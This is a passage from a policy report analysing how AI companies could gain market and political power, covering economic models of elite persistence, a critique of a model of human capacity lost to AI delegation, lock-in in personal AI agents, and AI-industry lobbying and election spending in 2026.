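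Zingales concludes that researchers should judge corporate influence by what firms obtain, since their lobbying spending is often tiny compared with their revenue. He cites a 2015 study by Lambert, which found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied. This is better evidence of influence than a spending total, though lobbying banks may differ from other banks in ways that also affect enforcement. Some of his other examples are weaker. For instance, US regulators dropped an antitrust case against Google during a presidency in which people from Google and associated entities visited the White House 427 times. The visits show that Google had access, but they don't show that this access led regulators to drop the case.

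The circle has lasted in some cases and broken in others. The East India Company received a 15-year trading monopoly in 1600 and used loans, lobbying and bribes to keep at least part of it for 233 years. Industrialists in the United States had enormous political power in the late nineteenth century but later lost much of it. Congress banned corporate donations to federal candidates in 1907, strengthened antitrust law in 1914 and broke up banking and utility groups in the 1930s. Zingales says it took four decades of reform to restore the balance.

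So the loop gain can fall below one after a period above it. Zingales names the media, the courts, campaign-finance rules and the dominant ideology among the things that determine how far the circle goes. He wants firms to keep some political power, because a state that faces no organised owners may seize their property.

His argument applies to AI companies only to the extent that they have market power. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration across the AI supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. US agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The index was about 1,150 for use of the most advanced AI models, roughly what nine equal firms would produce, and 1,410 for cloud computing. It was 8,100 for advanced chip packaging and 10,000 for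 the machines that print the most advanced chips.

Akimitsu acknowledges that concentration is not the same as market power. A customer can be locked in to one supplier even in a market with nine. Still, judging by these figures, Zingales's argument fits the makers of chips and chip-making machines better than the companies that sell AI agents.

### Elites that offset reforms

*Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) presents a formal model to explain why big political reforms sometimes change so little. After the American Civil War, slavery ended in the South and former slaves gained the vote. But landowners kept a low-wage plantation economy for decades by restricting workers' movement, taking away their vote and using violence.

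In the model, a small elite and a much larger group of citizens compete in every period. The winner sets the economic rules for that period, such as whether employers may hold wages down, and decides whether the next period will be democratic. Formal power comes from political institutions, while informal power, which Acemoglu and Robinson call de facto power, comes from wealth, weapons and the ability to organise.

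The elite's power is the amount its members spend on influence multiplied by how effective that spending is. The citizens' power is a random amount plus a fixed bonus if the country is a democracy. The amount is random because nobody can predict when a large crowd will organise. Citizens could also spend money on influence, but in the model none of them do, because each has much less at stake than a member of the elite.

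Each member of the elite keeps spending until another dollar would no longer improve the odds by enough to be worth a dollar. The prize for winning is the same whether or not the country is currently a democracy. If a dollar also buys the same amount of power in both cases, the elite will stop at the same odds in both. In a democracy, it has to spend more to get there:

extra spending = citizens' democratic bonus ÷ power bought per dollar

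Suppose democracy gives citizens 20 units of power, and each dollar the elite spends buys it two units. The elite spends ten dollars more, and its chance of winning is exactly what it was before democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance.

The result depends on the assumption that a dollar spent on influence buys as much under democracy. If democracy makes this spending less effective, the elite offsets only part of the reform. If the citizens' bonus is large enough, the elite may give up and democracy may become permanent, although this can also depend on what people expect to happen. An increase in the bonus that falls short of that level can strengthen the elite's dominance, because losing becomes worse for the elite and it spends more to avoid it. In another version of the model, where political institutions are harder to change than economic ones, democracy can survive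 while the elite keeps getting the economic rules it wants. Acemoglu and Robinson call this captured democracy.

The model suggests that some reforms at the invented benefits agency would last longer than others. A law giving claimants the right to a human review adds to their formal power, but a company with enough at stake could spend more to weaken the law. Limits on donations or on hiring former officials make each dollar spent on influence less effective. Strong competition between suppliers reduces what the company can gain from favourable rules.

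However, this model explains why power persists, not why it grows. The elite's spending does not depend on its earlier winnings, so one victory doesn't finance the next. Under full invariance, winning today doesn't improve the elite's odds tomorrow either. When the offset is only partial, there is some feedback, because an elite that wins and ends democracy is then more likely to win again. An industry that gets its way for thirty years may therefore look like part of a reinforcing loop when it keeps winning only because it has a lot at stake every year.

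### Delegation and the loss of human capacity

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, March 2026) tries to model people forgetting how to do their work, which neither of the previous models includes. The workshop paper imagines governments that use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Sahoo argues that these systems would draw officials' attention to dramatic events and away from slow dangers. Officials would delegate more to keep up, and would gradually lose the ability to question the systems' recommendations.

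The main equation gives next year's human capacity from this year's:

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δ·D(t) − α·[capacity unused])

- C(t) is human decision-making capacity in year t, meaning an institution's ability to contest and change the AI's recommendations. It is convenient to let 1 stand for full capacity.
- D(t) is delegation, the share of decisions about resources that the AI makes without human deliberation, from 0 to 1.
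- δ (delta) is the share of capacity that an institution loses per year if it delegates everything. Sahoo sets it at 0.08.
- α (alpha) is the further yearly loss when people don't use the capacity they have. Sahoo sets it at 0.09.
- The square bracket equals 1 in a year when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise.

With full delegation and disuse, an institution loses 17% of its remaining capacity every year (8% plus 9%). After ten years it has about 16% of its original capacity left (0.83^10).

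In a second equation, delegation rises when AI systems amplify dramatic events more strongly and when human capacity falls. Lower capacity therefore leads to more delegation, which lowers capacity further. Sahoo gives the direction of these effects but no formula for their size, so readers cannot recompute the paper's dates from the printed equations alone.

Those dates concern a threshold below which, Sahoo argues, rebuilding human capacity would cost more than any institution would rationally pay. The paper tests three sets of values:

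| Scenario | δ | α | Yearly loss at full delegation and disuse | Sahoo's time to irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.03 | 0.02 | 5% | 40–50 years |
| Baseline | 0.08 | 0.09 | 17% | 15–20 years |
| Fast | 0.15 | 0.15 | 30% | 8–12 years |

Sahoo stresses that the date varies a great deal but the endpoint does not, and says this should give policymakers confidence in the conclusion. But the endpoint follows from how the equation is written. Everything inside the brackets is subtracted from 1, so capacity can fall or stay the same but never rise. Any positive values of δ and α would have led to the same endpoint.

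Under the equation, an office that hands over one decision in ten and keeps its staff in good practice on the other nine still loses 0.8% of its capacity every year. It has about 45% left after a century and keeps declining. Hiring and teaching make no difference because the equation has no term for them. Sahoo also reports that capacity can recover under a package of strong reforms, including protected budgets and decisions reserved for people. The printed equation cannot produce that result, so the simulation must include something the equation leaves out.

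The threshold isn't in the equation either. Sahoo argues for it in prose, saying that an institution would always find it cheaper to use the AI than to retrain people. That may be true of some institutions, but the model assumes this claim, which is the one that most needs support.

### What happens if people can relearn

The version of the equation below adds training, which shows how much the model's results depend on leaving it out. This version is this report's own illustration and takes only the value δ = 0.08 from Sahoo's paper.

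Suppose an office delegates exactly the share of work that its people can no longer do, so that D = 1 − C. Ignore the separate loss from disuse by setting α to zero. Each year, training restores a share r of the missing capacity, which adds r(1 − C). Delegation removes δC(1 − C). The yearly change is the difference:

change in C = (1 − C)(r − δC)

The first bracket is positive whenever capacity is below full, so the sign of the second determines whether capacity rises or falls. If r is at least 0.08, capacity returns to full from any starting point. If r is smaller, capacity moves toward r/δ from either side, so after any initial drop below full it settles there. With r = 0.04, it settles at one half. With no training, it falls to zero, as in Sahoo's paper.

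An office at half capacity has a serious problem, but it would slowly recover if it doubled its training from 4% to 8%.

This version is probably too optimistic in assuming that training works just as well after all the experts have left. If newcomers instead learn from experienced colleagues, the gain from training is rC(1 − C) and the yearly change becomes C(1 − C)(r − δ). The halfway point then disappears. An office with any experts left recovers fully if r is above 0.08 and declines towards zero if r is below it. A training rate of 4%, which preserved half the capacity in the earlier version, now only delays the loss.

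The disagreement about irreversibility is therefore partly about where skill comes from. The benefits agency would be closer to the first version if it could recruit caseworkers from agencies that still decide claims by hand, and closer to the second if every agency had bought the same service in the same few years. Sahoo's proposal for protected budgets makes sense in both versions, since it would stop governments from cutting r whenever they need money for a crisis.

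### The numbers behind the model

Sahoo says that the values of δ and α come from research on organisations and skill, but several of the cited works are odd sources for the claims attached to them. For the claim that organisations lose 10–15% of their capability when someone leaves an important role, the paper cites Leggett (2021), *Feeding the Beast: Superintelligence, Corporate Capitalism and the End of Humanity*. For the claim that complex skills fade by 10–20% a month without practice, it cites a 2009 article by Lewandowsky and colleagues, *No Temporal Decay in Verbal Short-Term Memory*. It attributes its figure for the yearly loss of "adaptive capacity" to a 2007 article on whether diverse management teams help firms to expand abroad. The three titles give little reason to expect these figures, though the works may still contain them.

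The arithmetic is a clearer problem. Sahoo cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues as showing that people who rely on AI become 10–15% worse at correcting it each month, and concludes that the yearly loss is about 10–15%. A loss of 10% a month compounds to 72% a year, and 15% a month to 86%. If the monthly figures are right and the decline continues, δ should be many times higher. If the decline levels off after a few months, a constant yearly rate would not describe it. Experiments that measure skill loss directly would be a better basis for δ than this mixture of sources.

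Sahoo also tests the model against US federal spending, dividing it into prevention, such as planning and preparedness, and crisis response, such as disaster relief and stimulus. Sahoo reports that prevention spending fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in 2020 dollars, and never recovered after the financial crisis. Sahoo also reports that prevention fell from about 86% of total federal spending to about 52%.

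Those percentages cannot be right. Federal spending in 2007 was $2,730 billion, according to the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Total Government Expenditures*, and a later official table, *Federal Receipts by Source and Outlays by Function* (2025), gives almost the same total. The $150 billion was therefore about 5.5% of the budget, and less once converted from 2020 to 2007 dollars. National defence alone cost $551 billion that year. For 2024, the Congressional Budget Office (2024) projected spending of $6.8 trillion, so $92 billion was a little over 1% of the total.

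Sahoo's percentages may be shares of the two selected categories combined rather than of the whole budget, since both imply a total of about $175 billion. In that case, the fall in dollars could still be real, depending on which programmes Sahoo counted as prevention.

Even a corrected version would provide little evidence about AI, because the figures cover a period when no government had AGI to delegate to, and spending on prevention is a poor measure of whether officials can question a recommendation. Congress may also cut a programme for ordinary political reasons. Sahoo acknowledges that the test covers only one country and that the parameters are very uncertain, and calls for at least 30 years of data from ten or more organisations.

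Sahoo also suggests measuring how often officials challenge an AI system's recommendations, which an agency could start doing now. A falling rate would be hard to interpret by itself, because officials have less to challenge when the recommendations improve. Planting errors in some recommendations would help show whether officials had stopped noticing mistakes.

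## Market power and the new personal AI agents

The circle of money and political power that Zingales describes starts with market power, and the companies that sell access to AI models seem to have only a moderate amount of it. Personal AI agents could give them more. People connect these agents to their own email, calendar, shopping and payment accounts to run errands for them, often while the user is doing something else.

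Six large companies had a personal AI agent by the autumn of 2026. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched Muse on 8 September, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, presented its "dots" three weeks later, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, began testing Duet with people from a waiting list in October. Google offers Gemini Spark, Microsoft offers Copilot and SpaceX offers Grok Bot. Some of these products are so alike that OpenAI's finance chief mistakenly called dots "Muse" in an interview, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*.

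### Why an agent is harder to leave than a chatbot

Someone unhappy with a chatbot can easily switch to a rival. Max von Thun argues in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that AI companies need another way to keep customers as models become interchangeable, and that agents could provide one.

An agent becomes more useful as it learns about its user, and it can learn without the user doing anything. ChatGPT's memory, for example, used to rely on a list of saved facts, but since April 2025, OpenAI explains, a background process has also condensed past conversations. A user can easily copy a list of facts into a rival product, but a summary that software keeps rewriting from hundreds of conversations is harder to replace because the user may not know what it contains. Muse can remember a detail that a user mentions only once, such as a dinner guest's diet, and act on it later, according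 to Hindustan Times' *‘Works 24/7 to get things done’*.

The agent also needs access to the user's accounts. Muse keeps a user's logins on a dedicated computer in the cloud, where it can use passwords without seeing them, and the user decides whether it may only read email or also send it. These are sensible precautions, but a user who switched to a new supplier would have to make all these decisions again. Meta has good reason to want users to grant more access. In Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*, Vishal Shah, who runs AI products at Meta, says users have to get "more and more comfortable with giving it access to more".

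Links to other services probably do less to keep users from switching agents than their number suggests. Dots can connect to over 4,000 apps, and Duet works with over 6,000 connectors, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*. These links increasingly use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Business Standard's *How AI agent marketplaces could become the app stores* compares to a common plug. A shop that builds one connection can use it with ChatGPT, Claude and other agents, and a link that every rival also has doesn't stop users from switching. But Meta has private agreements that let Muse shop at Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, so a regular customer of those shops could lose something by moving to an agent without such deals.

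Shared protocols may not keep the market open. BEREC, a body of European telecoms regulators, says in a draft report that they could make switching easier but could also strengthen the companies that own the interfaces people use. InfoCom's *Ο BEREC εντοπίζει κινδύνους για το ανοιχτό διαδίκτυο από την AI* (2026) summarises the draft.

Bundling puts a company's own agent in products people already use, so it is there when they first want one. Muse runs inside WhatsApp, Google ties Gemini to Android phones, and Microsoft ties Copilot to Office. Companies without a phone or a messaging service bundle agents with their chatbots, which can lead people from a chatbot that was easy to leave to an agent that is not. Duet carries over the memory, skills and connected apps from a subscriber's Claude account, as CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* reported.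 OpenAI has since added dots to ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscriptions, for now at no extra charge, and switches them on by default for large corporate customers, according to The Geek's *OpenAI открыла доступ к персональному ИИ-агенту Dots подписчикам ChatGPT Plus*.

Suppose a woman has used the same agent for two years. It pays her bills through fourteen accounts, reorders her father's prescriptions and avoids booking the airline she refuses to fly with. She could cancel, but she would have to spend a weekend reconnecting everything, and the new agent would make all the mistakes that the old one had stopped making. She would therefore probably accept a 10% price increase to keep the old agent.

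France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, also expects lock-in. Its July 2026 opinion, *AI agents*, draws on about 40 contributions to a public consultation and concludes that stored user histories make switching costly and difficult. This is still a forecast for the newest personal agents. Muse, dots and Duet did not exist in July, so nobody could have measured how many of their users wanted to leave but gave up. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that people downloaded Muse about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks, but they may have done so only out of curiosity, and Muse users can disconnect any service at any time.

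### The Open Markets Institute's case

*New Gateway, Same Gatekeepers*, a report from the Open Markets Institute, warns that one or a few companies could come to stand between people and nearly everything they do online. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (George Colville, 2026) sets out the argument. The institute is a research and advocacy group that campaigns against monopolies, and Von Thun directs its European branch.

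Today someone who wants a kettle can look at a dozen shops. If she asks an agent to buy one, the company behind the agent decides which manufacturers are considered. A dominant company could charge shops a high commission to be included, or favour the brands that advertise with it. It could also use what it knows about her to work out the highest price she would accept. Competition limits this behaviour as long as users can easily switch agents, which is why lock-in is central to the report. Colville lists 29 Google products around the company's AI assistant, from email to maps, and 18 around Microsoft's. Many of them steer users towards the owner's other services.

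The institute wants governments to use competition law to stop large companies from favouring their own agents. It also wants them to ban invasive surveillance and to require agents and services to work together so that people can switch. Agents would also have to act in their users' interests. *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a separate Open Markets Institute report by Sally Hubbard, allows a weaker alternative to this duty, which is to make sure users understand when an agent is working for a company.

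Von Thun concedes that the market for agents is still competitive and that many of the harms are only beginning to appear. He argues for acting now because regulators in earlier digital markets waited until a few firms already dominated.

The European Union has a suitable law but has not applied it to AI agents. Its Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms, or gatekeepers, to let users transfer their data to a rival continuously. Bendinelli (2025) explains in *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age?* that a user could therefore keep an old agent running while a new one received the same data. The duty covers only services the European Commission has listed. No AI assistant was listed in December 2025, and the Commission's April 2026 review added no generative AI services, according to Kirkwood (2026) in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually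 Changes*.

Some critics doubt that the law covers the right companies. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a paper from a law-and-economics think tank, warns that rules designed around today's big platforms could soon be out of date because AI may change which companies act as intermediaries. On that view, agents might break Google's hold on search instead of extending it. Bundling makes Google less likely to lose its position than a company with no agent of its own, but it is too early to rule that out.

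### Training costs, running costs and chips

The cost of training the model behind an AI agent is largely fixed, so a company with more users spends less per user. In a hypothetical case where training costs $2 billion, a company with ten million users spends $200 per user, while one with five hundred million spends $4. The larger company can charge less or spend the difference on its next model. Its users also generate more data, which helps it improve the product and attract still more users.

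Korinek and Vipra (2025), which Akimitsu calls the most rigorous economic analysis of the subject, found that computing power, data and talent all favour large developers in this way. The advantage comes partly from scale and partly from scope, since the same researchers and computers can serve many products. The market for large models therefore tends to become concentrated even if no company breaks the rules. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, adds that neither restrictions on big technology companies nor more public investment can remove the barrier that rising training costs create. If so, the Open Markets Institute's remedies could help firms that build agents on other companies' models without producing many more firms that can train the best models.

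Sources describe the cost of running agents differently. A German trade article, etailment's *Agentic Commerce* (2026), describes the cost of each additional use as comparatively low. The French regulator found that the total cost of running agents substantially exceeds the cost of training and rises with use, because an agent works through a task in several stages. PPC Land's report on the regulator's full opinion cites an estimate by the consultancy EY that one multi-step task cost $1.20 on average in 2026, compared with $0.04 for a single answer in 2023. At that price, three tasks a day would cost $108 a month, more than the $100 starting price of OpenAI's Pro plan reported in CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

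Each user of a personal AI agent adds to its high running costs, so having many users is less of an advantage and being rich matters more. Google, Meta and Microsoft can cover losses on agents with income from advertising or office software, while a start-up has to keep finding investors. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* reported that one start-up, Instinct, raised $1 billion in its latest funding round, so newcomers can still enter the market, though the sum also suggests that staying in it is expensive.

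Competition is much weaker further down the supply chain. By Akimitsu's figures, three companies hold 63% of the cloud market, one company supplies about 86% of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and three make all of the fast memory those chips need. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips require, and banned its export to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu argues that the danger at such chokepoints is usually a total loss of supply rather than higher prices, because even a large price rise in a minor ingredient hardly changes the cost of the finished chip.

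These chokepoints make Meta and OpenAI dependent on suppliers, and in gallium's case on a foreign government that competition authorities cannot reach. They don't make either company dominant, though chip shortages would help the large agent companies, mainly against smaller rivals with less money to secure a supply.

### Market shares and money

The French regulator says OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84% of the market for AI agents. Even if each held 28%, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index would be at least 3 × 28², or 2,352. That is well above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market and about twice Akimitsu's figure for the use of advanced models.

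The two figures are compatible because they describe different customers. The regulator used Sensor Tower's worldwide data for May 2026 on products such as ChatGPT. Akimitsu used data from OpenRouter, which software developers use to send requests to whichever model they prefer, so its customers are unusually ready to switch. The regulator's figure represents the general public better, but it predates Muse and dots and counts chatbots as agents.

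A large share of users also does not guarantee a large income. OpenAI reported over 900 million weekly users and 50 million subscribers in March 2026. For every $10 a month that the average subscriber pays, OpenAI would receive $6 billion a year, before the cost of serving those subscribers. Advertising could bring in more, and OpenAI began testing it in ChatGPT in January 2026. Anthropic said a month later that it would keep Claude free of advertisements.

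It is uncertain whether any of this will cover the industry's investments. Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, has warned that stock markets may react badly if the billions invested in AI do not pay off quickly, etailment reported. Von Thun says the leading companies see agents as their path to profitability, but he also thinks doubts about AI's financial viability are legitimate. Companies therefore plan to gain resources from dependence on personal agents, but this part of the loop is not yet established.

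### What could weaken one company, and what could weaken them all

Competition between models is strong. A study by the economist Mert Demirer and others, which etailment summarises, found that the number of commercial models is growing quickly, prices are falling steeply and no model is best at everything. On OpenRouter, the largest provider had 19% of usage in July 2026 and no other reached 16%. This competition weakens each model developer but does little to weaken the industry as a whole, because customers who switch still rely on an AI company. A company's lead in models may also matter less once customers are tied to its agent. For example, the woman with fourteen connected accounts might not switch agents even if the best model came from a different developer every few months.

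Open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, could weaken the whole group's market power. A business that has a copy can keep using it after the developer raises prices or closes down, and cheap alternatives limit what other companies can charge. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, according to Akimitsu, who cautions that this is a snapshot of one platform. But running a downloaded model still requires chips, and the model doesn't come with a user's history or built into WhatsApp.

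Banks, airlines and shops have begun to block outside agents. Steve Dempsey reports in The Journal that JPMorgan Chase said it would stop external agents from logging in to customers' accounts, and that Citi and Bank of America followed. Delta Air Lines has prevented agents from booking flights. Amazon has blocked Muse, citing privacy and security risks, although its chief executive has indicated that the company is talking to others that want their agents to shop there.

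These blocks weaken agent companies as a group, since an agent that can't reach a bank account or the largest online shop is easier to do without. But they may strengthen some of those companies. Meta can negotiate with Walmart, while a ten-person start-up probably can't, and if access depends on private deals, the largest agent companies will get the most deals. The power that agent companies lose also goes to banks and retailers, which are large companies too. The blocks do help oversight in one way, because customers who have to log in themselves still see what happens in their accounts.

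Regulators have also intervened. Meta shut rival AI chatbots out of WhatsApp's service for businesses in January 2026. The European Commission found in April that a new fee had much the same effect as the ban, and in June it ordered Meta to restore access while its investigation continued. The order weakens Meta's advantage in bundling and helps competitors, including OpenAI, but it does not restrict people from handing over their decisions to an agent.

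### How market power affects human oversight

Lock-in weakens human oversight by making it harder for users to stop using an agent. Even users who are free to leave can lack the information they need to understand the agent's choices. In May 2026, the French regulator asked ChatGPT and Gemini 550 shopping questions and recorded which websites each system consulted and cited. For questions about finding a product, ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit 87.4% of the time but cited it in only 1.0% of its answers, so a shopper would rarely have learned that Reddit had been consulted. The regulator warns that the tests were not statistically significant, and it tested the models directly rather than through personal agents.

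Breaking up an agent monopoly could make its owner less powerful and still leave people supervising less of what their agents do. Muse requires the user's approval before it sends an email or buys something, but completes other tasks that Meta considers low-risk without it. If customers find the approval requests tiresome, a rival could attract them by making fewer. Competition would then speed up the handover to AI even with no single firm dominating the market, much as it does in Critch and Russell's story of automated companies.

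Market power alone mainly reduces customers' control over a company. The public can still control it through governments, as the WhatsApp order shows, although the order took five months and the investigation is unfinished. For that control to weaken too, agent companies would have to use their market position to influence the people who make and enforce the rules. Colville warns that they could do this directly, by shaping what political news users see. They could also spend money on politics, or sell agents to public offices that then find it too hard to act against their supplier.

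## AI companies' money in American and European politics

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the US federal government from July to September 2026, nearly 60% more than in the same months of 2025. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. These totals come from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, which is based on a review of official disclosures by the news division of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. The totals exclude Google, Meta and Microsoft, which still spend the most, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The newspaper also cites a count by the consumer group Public Citizen of more than 3,500 lobbyists working on AI in Washington, up 170% in three years.

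For companies that raise billions, $7.5 million a quarter is a small expense, and they and their investors spent far more on elections. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI rules in the United States in 2026. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation and opposes a patchwork of state rules. Its donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter oversight. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that the network's Public First Action committee raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

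A Bloomberg report, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, gives these figures, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the 2026 elections | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Winners among the candidates it backed for Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on one New York primary | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Alex Bores |

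The true totals may be higher. HR NEWS points out in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that Leading the Future has a non-profit arm that can pay for issue advertisements without disclosing its donors. Much of the known money is the personal wealth of founders and investors. Nobody has traced it to sales of AI to public offices, though the feedback loop depends on such sales funding political spending.

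Public First outspent its rival, so a campaigner for AI safety quoted by POGO is wrong that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The claim is closer to the truth for technology money as a whole. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Elon Musk alone put more than $445 million into the election, and that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. But these donors have many interests besides AI, so it is unclear how much of the money was about AI rules.

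### The New York primary and the November elections

Alex Bores, the state legislator who was the architect of New York's AI law, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. He became the first major target of Leading the Future's network. He lost and blamed AI "oligarchs", although the AI money supporting him was nearly twice the AI money opposing him and made up almost a quarter of Public First's total spending. The advertisements against him may still have cost him the seat, but the result alone doesn't show whether they did, because nobody knows how he would have done if both groups had stayed out.

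The win also hurt Leading the Future. It mobilised AI safety advocates, and OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. This is balancing feedback, because the group's political success reduced the money available for its next campaign.

In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Two-thirds of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Leading the Future backed 41 winners, but many of them ran in safe seats, so their wins are weak evidence of its influence. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which summarises reporting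 by TechCrunch, says that several Republicans backed by Public First lost, while the Democrats it backed did better. Public First's effect is also hard to judge, because a good year for Democrats would have produced that pattern without its help.

Money did not save candidates who were in trouble. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, and she lost in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points. By then, both networks had mostly stopped spending. HR NEWS reports that an analysis by The Intercept found they put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Leading the Future says it focused on primaries because money does more there to make a candidate's name known. The Intercept says the industry pulled back once it saw how unpopular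 it was, and both explanations may be right.

Candidates who receive this help may still go against the funders' wishes. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, has called for "federal guardrails". But a group that wants few new laws doesn't need a majority. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block it.

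### Expertise, access and jobs

Donations may not be the AI industry's most important way of influencing policy. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 anonymous interviews, each 40 to 60 minutes long, with people who work on AI policy, mostly in the United States. They included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and members of think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not contact anyone at companies that develop general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI, with examples. Two of the researchers then classified the answers independently.

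Agenda-setting, which means shaping the problems and solutions that policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. A company might argue that regulation would hand victory to China, or offer its own voluntary safety policy as the model for a law. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in ten, and control of information, such as withholding details of how a model was made, in nine. Interviewees named donations and gifts as important in only four.

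Expertise helps the industry even when companies are telling the truth. The former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with an army about its own statistics. The staffer also thought that offices with more technical staff, whom companies sometimes help fund, are a little less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. That could be because the staff are loyal to the industry, or because they can see which rules would not work.

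People also move between jobs in government and at AI companies. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. The interviewees disagreed about how much such moves matter today. One expected them to become more common once there are rules to interpret, because the people who wrote the first rules will be valuable hires.

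Most of the interviewees did not think that the industry had captured US AI policy. Wei and colleagues define capture strictly, as an outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry influence caused. The interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would have struggled to agree on whether an outcome met the first condition. The counts show which ways of influencing policy well-placed people notice, and these may differ from the ones that work. They also date from January and February 2024, a year and a half before Leading the Future existed, so the low ranking of donations is probably out of date.

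In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news articles published around large international AI events and found 27 patterns of corporate capture, similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are a good source for what companies try but a poor one for how often they succeed, because a lobbying campaign that changes nothing is rarely news.

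Public comments on proposed rules are one channel of company influence that is open to inspection. Before a US agency makes a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal and consider the comments it receives. If companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, this should be visible in their comments. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten agencies, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

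Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone. This could be because businesses have less of an information advantage than critics fear, or because they can make their case in private meetings and so put little effort into public comments. The study counted what commenters cited and did not test whether any agency changed its position.

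Nvidia is an example of a company with private access to political leaders. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let it sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues write that this followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had cultivated a close relationship with the president. The timing suggests that the lobbying influenced the decision, although the administration may have had other reasons. Nvidia has since halted the shipments, and by November 2026 leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

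### The attempt to stop states from regulating AI

Much of the industry wants a federal law that would override, or "preempt", state laws on AI. It argues that companies selling one product in fifty states should be able to follow one set of rules, and that small companies can least afford the lawyers needed to follow many. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2025, of which 131 were enacted. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA assumes would follow. Opponents reply that Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so overriding state laws could leave nothing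 in their place.

The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which supporters put into a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was instrumental in defeating it, according to WTOP News' *White house urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Late in 2025, supporters tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. Senator Brian Schatz had promised that Democrats would block the whole bill if it included preemption, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*.

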